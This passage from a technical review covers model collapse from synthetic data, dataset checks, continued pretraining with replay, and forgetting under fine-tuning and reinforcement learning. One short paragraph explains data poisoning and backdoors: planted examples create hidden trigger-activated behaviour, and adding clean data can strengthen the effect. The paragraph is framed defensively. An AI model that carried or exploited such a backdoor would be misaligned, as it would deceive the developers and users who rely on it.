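where *p* is the synthetic share and *D* measures how far the rule behind the synthetic answers departs from the true one. More data of the same mixture can't remove this error. Its size, however, depends on *p* squared. At 1% it is a ten-thousandth of *D*, and at 25% a sixteenth. This is compatible with the bound for accumulated data, because an error can stay below a ceiling and still never fall to zero.

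Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies less well to frequent small updates. A company that fine-tunes its assistant every month on only the last month's conversations comes much closer to replacing its data than a laboratory that pretrains on the whole web. Storing the original examples for replay is an inexpensive fix, but it is unclear how many the company needs. Keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data can be too little.

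Training on web text can work better when developers add synthetic text made for the purpose. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster, and training only on newly generated textbooks did notably worse than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually overtook plain web text, while one with two-thirds fell behind it. The study covers a single round of training, so it can't show whether the gains would last if the next generator were trained on the current one's output.

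### Filtering with an outside check

Developers usually generate many synthetic examples and train only on those that pass a check. The result depends on where the check comes from. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a checker that accepts an example only if it lies close enough to the checker's own estimate. At first this removes random errors and the model improves. Over many rounds, though, the model converges on the checker's estimate, including any error in it. Making the checker stricter changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges on.

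In one experiment, an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining, until its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, its output degraded badly. The improvement depended on the filter supplying information that was missing from the 500 images, and a model that checks its own work has no such source.

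In each round of an experiment by Song and colleagues, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. If *p*(*c*) is the model's probability of writing program *c* and *r*(*c*) is the chance that the filter accepts it, the next round learns from a distribution proportional to *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*). When *r*(*c*) is the same for everything the model writes, it cancels out, and the model trains on the same distribution it already produces. This is nearly what happened when a model judged its own programs by answering yes or no. Its approval rose over the rounds while its scores on programming tests fell.

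Fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiles, kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but the models still ended below their starting point under every rule tested. A program can compile and still solve the wrong problem, so checks work best when they test what matters. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) lists strict, verifiable signals among the successes of synthetic data and closed loops without a lasting outside signal among the failures.

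### Why bad data can survive cleaning

Most filters check one example at a time, so they can miss faults that are visible only across many. A single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, and a reviewer would have no reason to reject it. Filtering by keyword also removes good examples. OpenAI found, for instance, that most mentions of frogs in its data were legitimate. Deleting an example also does not change a checkpoint already trained on it, and that checkpoint can generate new training data with the same fault in different words.

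Attackers can also plant bad examples in the training data. This is called data poisoning, and it can give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean data can make the effect of poisoned examples stronger, so reducing the poisoned share this way does not guarantee a small effect. A developer who discovers a poisoned source should remove it and go back to a checkpoint that was not trained on it, which requires good records.

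### Checking a dataset before training

A dataset's provenance is the record of where each example came from and when, which model version wrote any part of it, and what later processing changed. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that keeps this record for every example and stores the reason for each rejection. A developer who finds a fault can use the record to trace everything derived from the same source. Web text has no such record, and *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that nobody can be certain of the origin of any single example. The archive date is a useful substitute, because humans wrote almost all text archived before 2022.

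The next check is for duplicates. A passage that appears 50 times has roughly 50 times the influence on training, regardless of its quality. Software finds exact copies easily, and it finds near copies by looking for long runs of shared words. Model-written data also needs a count of how many different sources it came from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that relying on a few synthetic sources instead of many makes the model more fragile.

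To estimate the share of synthetic text, a developer can run a detector, but the raw count of flagged documents is misleading. If the detector flags a share *f* of all documents, catches a share *s* of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags a share *e* of the human ones, the true synthetic share is

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of a collection, and it catches 90% of machine-written documents but wrongly flags 3% of human-written ones. About 2.3% of the collection is then machine-written, so deleting every flagged document would remove more human writing than machine writing. Error rates also vary with language, length and type of site. Visokay and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the false alarm rate from web pages archived before ChatGPT, when nearly every flag had to be wrong.

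Finally, the developer needs a test set of real data that has not been used in any round of training, since a test set written by the model would share its blind spots. The developer can check for leaks by searching the training data for runs of text that also occur in the test. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched for matches of ten consecutive units and found them in 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents, or 0.057%, in the worst case. This search would miss a reworded test question. Setting aside whole conversations, customers or websites before generating anything from them is safer. The test set also needs enough rare cases to reveal early collapse. If landlords account for 1% of a 1,000-question test, only ten questions can show that the model is getting worse on the subject, so the developer should collect a few hundred more and score them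 separately.

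## Training further on newer text

Once the data are ready, a developer can use them for continued pretraining, in which the model again learns by predicting the next token. How much the model learns and forgets depends on the starting checkpoint, the size of the training steps, the mix of new and old text, and how long training lasts.

### The starting checkpoint and the learning rate

The learning rate, η in the formula for forgetting, sets the size of each training step. In pretraining, developers usually raise it quickly from zero and then lower it over the rest of the run so that the weights settle. Pretraining therefore ends at a very low rate. If training continues at that rate, the model hardly learns the new text. A higher rate speeds up learning, but by the same formula, doubling the rate roughly quadruples the damage each step does to a fully learned ability.

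Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, trained existing models on new text by raising the learning rate, lowering it again and mixing in some old text. Old text made up 5% of the training mix when the new text was English, like the old, and 25% when it was German. In both cases the updated model matched, on average, a model trained from scratch on all the data, and updating took much less computation. The English result held for a model with 10 billion weights, but they tested German only on one with 405 million.

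A developer who expects to update a model many times can avoid raising the learning rate in every round by using a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final decay phase. The developer saves a checkpoint just before the decay phase, releases the model produced by that phase, and starts the next round from the saved checkpoint. *CoPeP* (2026) applies this to protein models, where the sixth round starts after 450,000 steps of earlier training, none of them from a decay phase. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports less forgetting when the rate stays constant between rounds than when it is repeatedly raised and lowered. However, a company that downloads an open model often gets only the final checkpoint, so it can't start from the one saved before the decay phase.

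The latest checkpoint isn't always the best one from which to start lowering the learning rate. Developers at the e-commerce company Shopify had little data for training a model on product search, and its search scores tended to get worse late in the constant-learning-rate phase. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) explains that they compared several checkpoints and lowered the rate from the best, which was an earlier one.

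The best peak learning rate also depends on the size of the round. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest returning to roughly the original peak, but their rounds had at least 100 billion tokens. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied small monthly updates in *TiC-LM* and got the best results with a peak 30 times lower than the original. Short trial runs at several rates take little compute and can help developers choose.

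### Mixing in old text

Replay reduces forgetting because each training step also adjusts the model to reduce errors on old text. Under a fixed token budget, replay leaves less room for new text, so a run of 200 billion tokens with 25% replay can include only 150 billion new ones.

Developers choose very different shares of replayed data. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one model trained on 50 billion tokens with 60% replay, and a DeepSeek coding model trained on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. They recommend testing several shares in short runs, since the differences show up early. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), replay matters most when the new kind of text was rare in the original pretraining.

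The quality of the old text matters too. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted an open Qwen model to legal, tax and news work. In small trials, replacing a public replay collection with a more carefully selected one raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

### Six models updated with newer web pages

The most encouraging evidence that a model can learn from newer text without losing much comes from Öncel and colleagues' study of time-incremental continued pretraining. They trained two OLMo2 models, three Llama models and one Gemma model on educational web pages from after each model's cutoff, up to June 2025. They did not deliberately replay earlier training data. They tested the models on about 35,000 questions generated from daily news using Dai and colleagues' method, split into questions about events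 before and after the cutoff.

Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff. The average F1 score rose by 0.043, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.09 for OLMo2 7B to a loss of 0.01 for Llama 3.2 1B. Five models also improved on older events, though the gain for Llama 3.1 8B rounds to zero. The average gain on older events across all six models was 0.027. Each result comes from the model's best-performing learning rate, so a developer choosing the rate in advance should expect slightly smaller gains.

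Five of the six models still improved on questions from pages published after the last training text, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. Part of the overall gain therefore can't come from training on text about the events in the questions. The new text may have helped the models interpret recent news in general, or made them better at this type of question.

Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to overlap between web crawls. Only about 30–40% of the addresses in the crawls they used were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, so the new data included a good deal of old material, which acted as replay. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training on a version without the repeated pages.

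General abilities also seemed stable. Every model's average score on 13 standard tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value. Scores on individual tests changed more. OLMo2 7B fell from 64% to 58% on commonsense questions and from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic, but rose from 79% to 84% on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

### What the average hides

Öncel and colleagues also counted how many answers each update fixed and how many it broke. The table shows their results for true-or-false questions, as percentages of all questions in each group.

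| Model | Before cutoff: fixed | Broken | Net | After cutoff: fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 | 25.3 | 13.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 | 20.6 | 15.6 | +5.1 |
| OLMo2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 | 21.5 | 16.7 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 | 18.1 | 13.2 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 16.0 | 14.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | −1.1 |

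On older events, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy hardly changed, but the update changed 8.5% of its answers from right to wrong. The model originally got about 74% right, so its negative flip rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong, was about 11.5%, or one in nine. Two models lost accuracy on these questions, although the paper's text mentions only one. The figures for OLMo2 7B may be unreliable, because their net gain of 16.7 points doesn't match the paper's accuracy table, which shows a rise from 62% to 69%.

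A broken answer doesn't always mean the model lost a fact. A model that doesn't know the answer to a true-or-false question is still right about half the time, and a small change in its weights can change a correct guess to a wrong one. The table therefore overstates both the loss and the gain of knowledge by an unknown amount. On multiple-choice questions about older events, where guesses are less often right, the updates broke between 1.6% and 11.7% of answers.

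Updates that fixed more answers also broke more. Across 191 results from different models and settings, the best-fitting line was

broken = 0.60 × fixed + 2.5 percentage points

On this line, an update that fixes 20% of answers breaks 14.5%, and one that fixes less than about 6% breaks more than it fixes. Still, 82% of the results showed a net gain.

### Less data, and two best learning rates

The updates needed little text. Öncel and colleagues compared 6 billion tokens of the highest-rated pages with 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. Using the larger set instead made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma, and raised the score of OLMo2 1B only from 0.49 to 0.51. Repeating the smaller set seven times didn't help Gemma either. In the two models whose progress they tracked, most of the improvement came in the first third of the run.

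Across nine learning rates tried on Gemma, factual scores peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and then fell, while the average on the 13 general tests was still rising at 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times higher. That rise came from three tests, which covered science questions, easy school science questions and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The other ten fell on average. At the highest rate, arithmetic fell from 55% to 47%. A developer should therefore choose the rate by the abilities that the service needs rather than by a general average.

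LoRA with large added matrices raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on recent events from 0.484 to 0.534, and full training raised it to 0.540. LoRA used less memory than full training but took about as long.

### More than a hundred updates in a row

Öncel and colleagues also updated one model, Llama 3.2 3B, in three rounds, each with six months of text. It ended up performing almost the same as a copy trained on all the text at once. Its score on older events rose from 0.536 to 0.552 after the first round, then fell to 0.550 after the second and 0.535 after the third. Although the final score was close to the original, three rounds are too few to rule out a slow decline.

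Li and colleagues, working at Apple, tested a much longer sequence. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 Common Crawl and then updated it 113 times, once for each later crawl up to July 2024. Each update used about 2.9 billion tokens. With replay, a share α of these came from the newest month and the rest equally from all earlier months. The table compares perplexity (lower is better) with that of a model trained from scratch on all months.

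| Method | Older months | Month just added | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | 440 billion |
| Penalty on changing important weights | +5.7% | +1.1% | 440 billion |
| Half replay (α = 1/2) | +0.7% | +0.7% | 440 billion |
| Equal share for every month | +0.1% | +4.5% | 440 billion |
| Half replay, with a lower peak rate each round | −0.2% | +1.6% | 440 billion |
| Training from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | 1.16 trillion |

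Training only on new text caused marked forgetting of old text. Replaying old text as half of the training data prevented most of this forgetting. Giving every month an equal share of the data reduced forgetting slightly more, but by the last update the newest month made up less than 1% of the data, and the model learned it poorly.

With half replay and a falling peak learning rate, the model roughly matched the series of models trained from scratch while using 2.6 times less compute. This reduction applies only if a developer needs an up-to-date model throughout the decade. A developer who needed one only in July 2024 could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model used.

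These results weaken the idea that repeated pages are enough to prevent forgetting. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so their crawls also repeated old pages, and the model still forgot. But they measured forgetting by how well the model predicted all kinds of old web text, including its style and formatting. On Wikipedia facts that had stayed the same, the model trained only on new text did almost as well as the others. It also averaged 49.6% on 22 general tasks, compared with 50.1% with half replay. Facts that keep appearing on the web seem to survive repeated updates better than the ability to predict old pages word by word.

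Replay can also preserve outdated material. It helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library from before the first crawl. But it made the model worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because replay gave more weight to pages written before PyTorch existed.

### When words disappear from the training text

Forgetting is much worse when the new text has little in common with the old. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 on German text without replay, and its scores on general tasks fell by 10.8 percentage points.

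Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of this kind of damage to one part of the network. A language model's last layer has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, called an output embedding. To predict the next token, the model compares its representation of the text so far, *h*, with every row, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient of the error with respect to its row is

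(*p* − 1)*h* if it is the correct next token

*ph* if it is not

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which pulls the correct token's row towards *h* and pushes every other row away. When a model trains on Korean text, an English word such as "tax" is almost never the correct token, so training almost always pushes its row away. Each push is tiny, but most are in a similar direction.

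Tiny gradients would do little harm if the steps were equally tiny. But Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts each step to the usual size of the gradient:

step = η × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

*m* is a running average of the gradient, √*v* is its typical size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is always 10⁻⁷, then *m* and √*v* are both 10⁻⁷. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 0.91η, nearly as large as for a gradient a thousand times bigger. The rows of absent tokens therefore drift by almost η per step, and when English text appears again, the model assigns those words too little probability.

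To test this explanation, Han and colleagues kept one group of weights fixed at a time while training models on Korean. Fixing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31–51% in five models without reducing what they learned. Fixing the same number of weights in the main body of the network reduced forgetting by only 0.4–12.3%.

Their remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. In the example above, this shrinks the step to about 0.001η. Tokens that appear often have larger gradients, so their steps shrink much less. Across seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, the change removed 39–68% of the forgetting. On a small Qwen model, the new setting reduced forgetting by 69.5%, 1% replay reduced it by 27.7%, and the two together reduced it by 79.8%. Correcting the rows after training recovered less than 5%, so a developer has to make the change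 before the run begins.

The remedy is less reliable than these averages suggest, since in two of six runs with one model it recovered little and the model learned less Korean. It also depends on the new text leaving out much of the old vocabulary. Developers can check this beforehand by counting tokens. Newer English web pages still contain most common English words, so the remedy would probably do little for the kind of update that Öncel and colleagues studied.

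### Replaying what the model is forgetting

A fixed replay share spends the same effort on old material whether or not the model is losing it. Thede and colleagues instead let old and new examples compete for places in each training batch. They score each example by how far the model's current loss, its prediction error, exceeds a reference:

new example: current loss − loss of a model trained only on the new text

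old example: current loss − loss of the original model

The highest-scoring examples go into each batch. An old passage is scored by how much its loss has risen, and a new passage by how far its loss exceeds a specialist model's. Suppose the loss on an old passage has risen from 2.0 to 2.3, and the loss on a new passage is 2.4, where a specialist model reaches 2.2. The old passage scores 0.3 and the new one 0.2, so the old one is chosen first. Old examples score zero at the start because the model has not yet forgotten anything. Replay of old examples then grew as forgetting appeared, and reached 19–32% of each batch by the end of the runs.

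With this method, a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model from Nvidia learned legal text as well as it did with 10% fixed replay, and its general task scores fell by 4.9 points rather than 6.7. The advantage was less clear for Qwen3.5, whose original training data are not public, so Thede and colleagues had to replay Nvidia's data. Their method taught the 9-billion-weight model German text slightly better than 32% fixed replay did, but the model lost 6.1 points rather than 3.9.

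The method needs an extra model trained on the new text, and it has to score twice as many examples as it uses. A smaller model can do this work. Batches chosen with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model also worked for a 35-billion-weight one, giving results close to those of 32% fixed replay.

### Repeating the later stages of training

Continued pretraining usually starts from a base model, one that has not yet gone through SFT and RL, so the developer then has to repeat those stages. Öncel and colleagues tested whether the model retains the new knowledge after this further training. After identical SFT, the updated OLMo2 7B answered 53% of the news questions correctly, compared with 48% for a copy without the update. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best scores were 54% with the update and 51% without it.

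They then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The updated OLMo2's lead grew from five points to six, while the updated Llama's shrank from three to one. Two models are too few to show what caused the difference.

A company can also start from a finished assistant, which has already been through the later stages of training. Chen and colleagues trained such a model, a Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, on 200 billion tokens and found that this disproportionately damaged the abilities it had gained in the later stages. Lower learning rates, shorter runs and LoRA reduced the damage, but reduced learning to a similar extent.

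Merging worked better. It takes a weighted average of the checkpoints from before and after the run:

merged weights = λ × new weights + (1 − λ) × old weights

The best results came from training heavily on the new text and then merging the old and new weights with a small λ, which kept most of the old weights. This recovered most of the lost general ability. After the same fine-tuning, the merged model did better on both specialist and general tests than a model without continued pretraining.

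Chen and colleagues then tuned the merged model with DPO and RL, because ordinary SFT quickly damaged its general abilities. The finished model averaged 78.5% on the company's tests, compared with 73.0% for the original Qwen3.5, but its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. Continued pretraining may not be the only cause of the lower coding score, since coding also got slightly worse during the first round of DPO.

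## Tuning a model again: what each training method makes it forget

Like Thomson Reuters, any developer who fine-tunes an assistant for a new task has to choose a training method. Two methods can teach the task equally well but cause very different losses in the model's other abilities. In 2025, two research groups reported that models forget less under RL than under SFT. They attributed this to RL being on-policy, meaning it trains a model on answers the model has just produced. Studies from 2026 dispute that explanation, and one of them found heavy forgetting under RL too.

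### Measuring how far a model has moved

Much of the argument concerns KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over possible answers *y*,

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B. The old model, *P*, gives each of them half the time. After an update, the new model, *Q*, gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Then

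KL(*P*‖*Q*) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If B's share falls to 1%, the values become 1.61 and 0.64. As B disappears, KL(*P*‖*Q*) grows without limit, while KL(*Q*‖*P*) never exceeds 0.69. The two differ because each averages over answers from the distribution named first. *P* gives answer B half the time, so KL(*P*‖*Q*) heavily penalises a new model that has dropped it. *Q* rarely gives B, so losing B barely affects KL(*Q*‖*P*), which is large only when *Q* gives answers that *P* almost never gives.

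When researchers describe training this way, *P* is the target and *Q* is the model. Forward KL is KL(target‖model), and reverse KL is KL(model‖target). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the key difference is whether the samples come from the target or from the model. SFT takes example answers from a target and makes them more probable, which minimises forward KL. RL usually maximises the average reward *r* minus a penalty, β × KL(model‖old model), and the distribution that does this best is

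target(*y*) ∝ old model(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL divergence to a target distribution made up of the old model's answers, reweighted by their rewards.

In the 2025 experiments, SFT preserved old abilities less well, even though it minimises forward KL, which penalises a model for dropping answers.

### The evidence that RL preserves more

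In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO. GRPO is a common form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six older tests of abilities such as commonsense reasoning and programming. Scores on the older tests hardly changed as the new task improved with RL, but they fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the older tests.

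*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. The SFT examples were correct answers written by a larger Llama model, and GRPO rewarded correct answers. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
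|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

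GRPO caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases, but both models learned to follow instructions better with SFT.

Both groups tried to find which of the differences between RL and SFT explains why RL causes less forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, mostly learned less than GRPO but also caused little forgetting in most cases. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty. They found that RL preserved old abilities about as well when it ignored wrong answers, while a method that learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. These results suggest that RL probably causes less forgetting because it learns from on-policy answers.

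A model can learn with little forgetting from answers it wrote slightly earlier in training. Two Qwen models that wrote new SFT examples at the start of each pass through the data matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every training step. However, a model that wrote all its SFT examples before training began still forgot a great deal.

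### Why a model's own answers might protect it

Suppose a model gives one correct answer to a question 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the other 20%. If a developer discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest, the correct answers end up at 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution has the smallest KL(new‖old) of any that is always right, here ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. SFT on a teacher's examples that always use the rarer correct answer also makes the model always right, but the divergence is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61. The "razor" in the paper's title is RL's tendency to find the solution closest to the old model.

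They tested the idea on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any odd answer for an odd digit and any even answer for an even one, so many different sets of labels were equally correct. KL(old‖new), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whether it had learned by SFT or RL. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34–58%. When the researchers chose the SFT labels that minimised the divergence, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. The advantage of RL therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on, and a developer can give SFT the same advantage by choosing examples that keep the divergence small.

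In language models, the same relation accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* found a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation if the relation is a straight line. Sometimes a smaller divergence came with more forgetting. When a small Llama model learned general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers produced a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but a bigger loss on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9).

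Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give a mathematical account of how SFT can erase old behaviour. Their model puts a share β of its probability on old behaviour and 1 − β on new behaviour. If the two don't overlap and the model already represents the new behaviour correctly, the forward KL of SFT on new data alone is

ln(1/(1 − β))

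This is 1.39 when β = 0.75, 0.69 when β = 0.5, and zero when β = 0. Training therefore keeps reducing the old share until nothing is left, because any probability on old behaviour is probability taken away from the new examples. Reverse KL to a target that contains a share α of old behaviour is instead

β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))

which is smallest when β = α, so the old behaviour survives.

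The comparison favours reverse KL because its target includes the old behaviour, while the SFT data don't. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that if old examples make up a share λ of the SFT data, the best β is λ, so forward KL preserves old behaviour when replay puts it in the target. With reverse KL, replay leaves the target unchanged but helps ensure that small training batches contain some old behaviour. The analysis doesn't fully explain the experiments, because RL preserved old abilities even without the KL penalty that would put old behaviour in its target. It also treats all answers as one pool, whereas a language model trains on a new task's prompts and may then fail on different, older ones.

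*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows one way that training on new prompts can spoil old answers even if every example is correct. In the paper's simple classifier, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are equally correct, but a teacher may prefer one of them. SFT raises the score of the teacher's preferred wording for prompts like those in the new task. On some other prompts, that wording can then outscore every correct answer. RL rewards all correct wordings equally, so a model that starts with no bias toward one wording doesn't acquire one. The proof depends on that starting point, and real models are already biased toward some wordings.

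### Forgetting under RL

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that earlier studies used old or narrow tasks, some of which may have been in the models' pretraining data, and so underestimated how much RL makes models forget. They trained Qwen3-VL models on five image-and-text tasks in sequence. The tasks were released between May and October 2025 and included navigation, medical questions and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for the model with 4 billion weights. GSPO is a newer relative of GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own method.

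| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

All three methods caused substantial losses on the five tasks: 11 points for GRPO, 14 for GSPO and 22 for SFT. The model's average across eleven other tests also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after SFT.

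Luo and colleagues trace the problem to where the usual KL penalty is measured. It compares the old and new models only on the new task's prompts, and two models can agree on those while disagreeing on older ones. They prove a limit on the damage that uses the old prompts instead:

change in average reward on an old task ≤ *B* √(*HD*/2)

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average KL(old‖new) per token, measured on the old model's answers to the old task's prompts. With *B* = 1, *H* = 200 and *D* = 0.0001, the loss can't exceed 0.1, or ten percentage points of accuracy if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With *D* = 0.01, the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible loss. The formula is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how much a model will forget.

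They conclude that the ordinary penalty restricts learning without reliably improving retention. Their figures are slightly more favorable to it. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy between learning a task and finishing the sequence from about 11 points to 6.5 in the 4-billion-weight model, and from about 12 to 6.5 in the 2-billion-weight model. But the smaller model learned so much less with the penalty that it finished with 42.3% accuracy, compared with 44.3% without it.

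### Protecting selected weights

Old prompts are often unavailable, for example because a company has deleted its customers' data. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, tries to limit the damage without them by adding a penalty to training:

½ Σ *F*ₖ (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

Here θ̃ₖ is the old value of weight *k*, θₖ is its new value, and *F*ₖ measures how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. For small changes, a penalty of this form approximates the KL divergence on the old prompts. The developer has to compute *F*ₖ while the old data are still available, which takes extra time and memory.

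CPO avoids this computation by assuming that the weights that changed most while the model learned a task matter most to that task. After each task, it adds the weights that changed most in each matrix to a protected list, and it penalizes changes to them in later training. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO's 55.9% and far below CPO's 67.3%.

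The penalty also depends on the absolute size of each change rather than its square. A squared penalty is tiny for small changes (0.0001 for a change of 0.01), so many of them can add up. With a squared penalty on the same weights, final accuracy was 57.4%.

CPO worked less well on the smallest model, which still lost 11.5 points between learning and the end of the sequence. The protected list is also empty during the first update, so CPO doesn't protect a newly downloaded model the first time a company tunes it. The list then grows with every task, so a long series of updates might leave too few free weights for learning. Five tasks are too few to show whether this happens.

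### Learning rate, drift and the limits of on-policy data

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested the on-policy explanation using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a stronger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Distillation let them change whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers while keeping everything else the same. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

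The learning rate had the largest effect on forgetting. Across three reasoning tasks, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. With forward KL, the students reached 71–73% accuracy on the new tasks at both rates, so the higher rate caused more forgetting for almost no gain. Whether the students wrote the training answers themselves (on-policy training) made little difference to forgetting, but students trained on their own answers did better on a harder version of an arithmetic task.

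RL's advantage in the earlier studies can't be put down to the learning rate alone. The 7- and 8-billion-weight models in *Retaining by Doing* were trained at 5 × 10⁻⁶, half of Piskorz and colleagues' lower rate, and still lost between 5.6 and 38.5 points with SFT. Rates aren't strictly comparable across models and datasets, but in a separate test, a lower rate reduced forgetting and left SFT short of the target accuracy even after more passes through the data. Distillation may tolerate low rates better because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, while an ordinary SFT example gives only one token. The students also had at most 1.5 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

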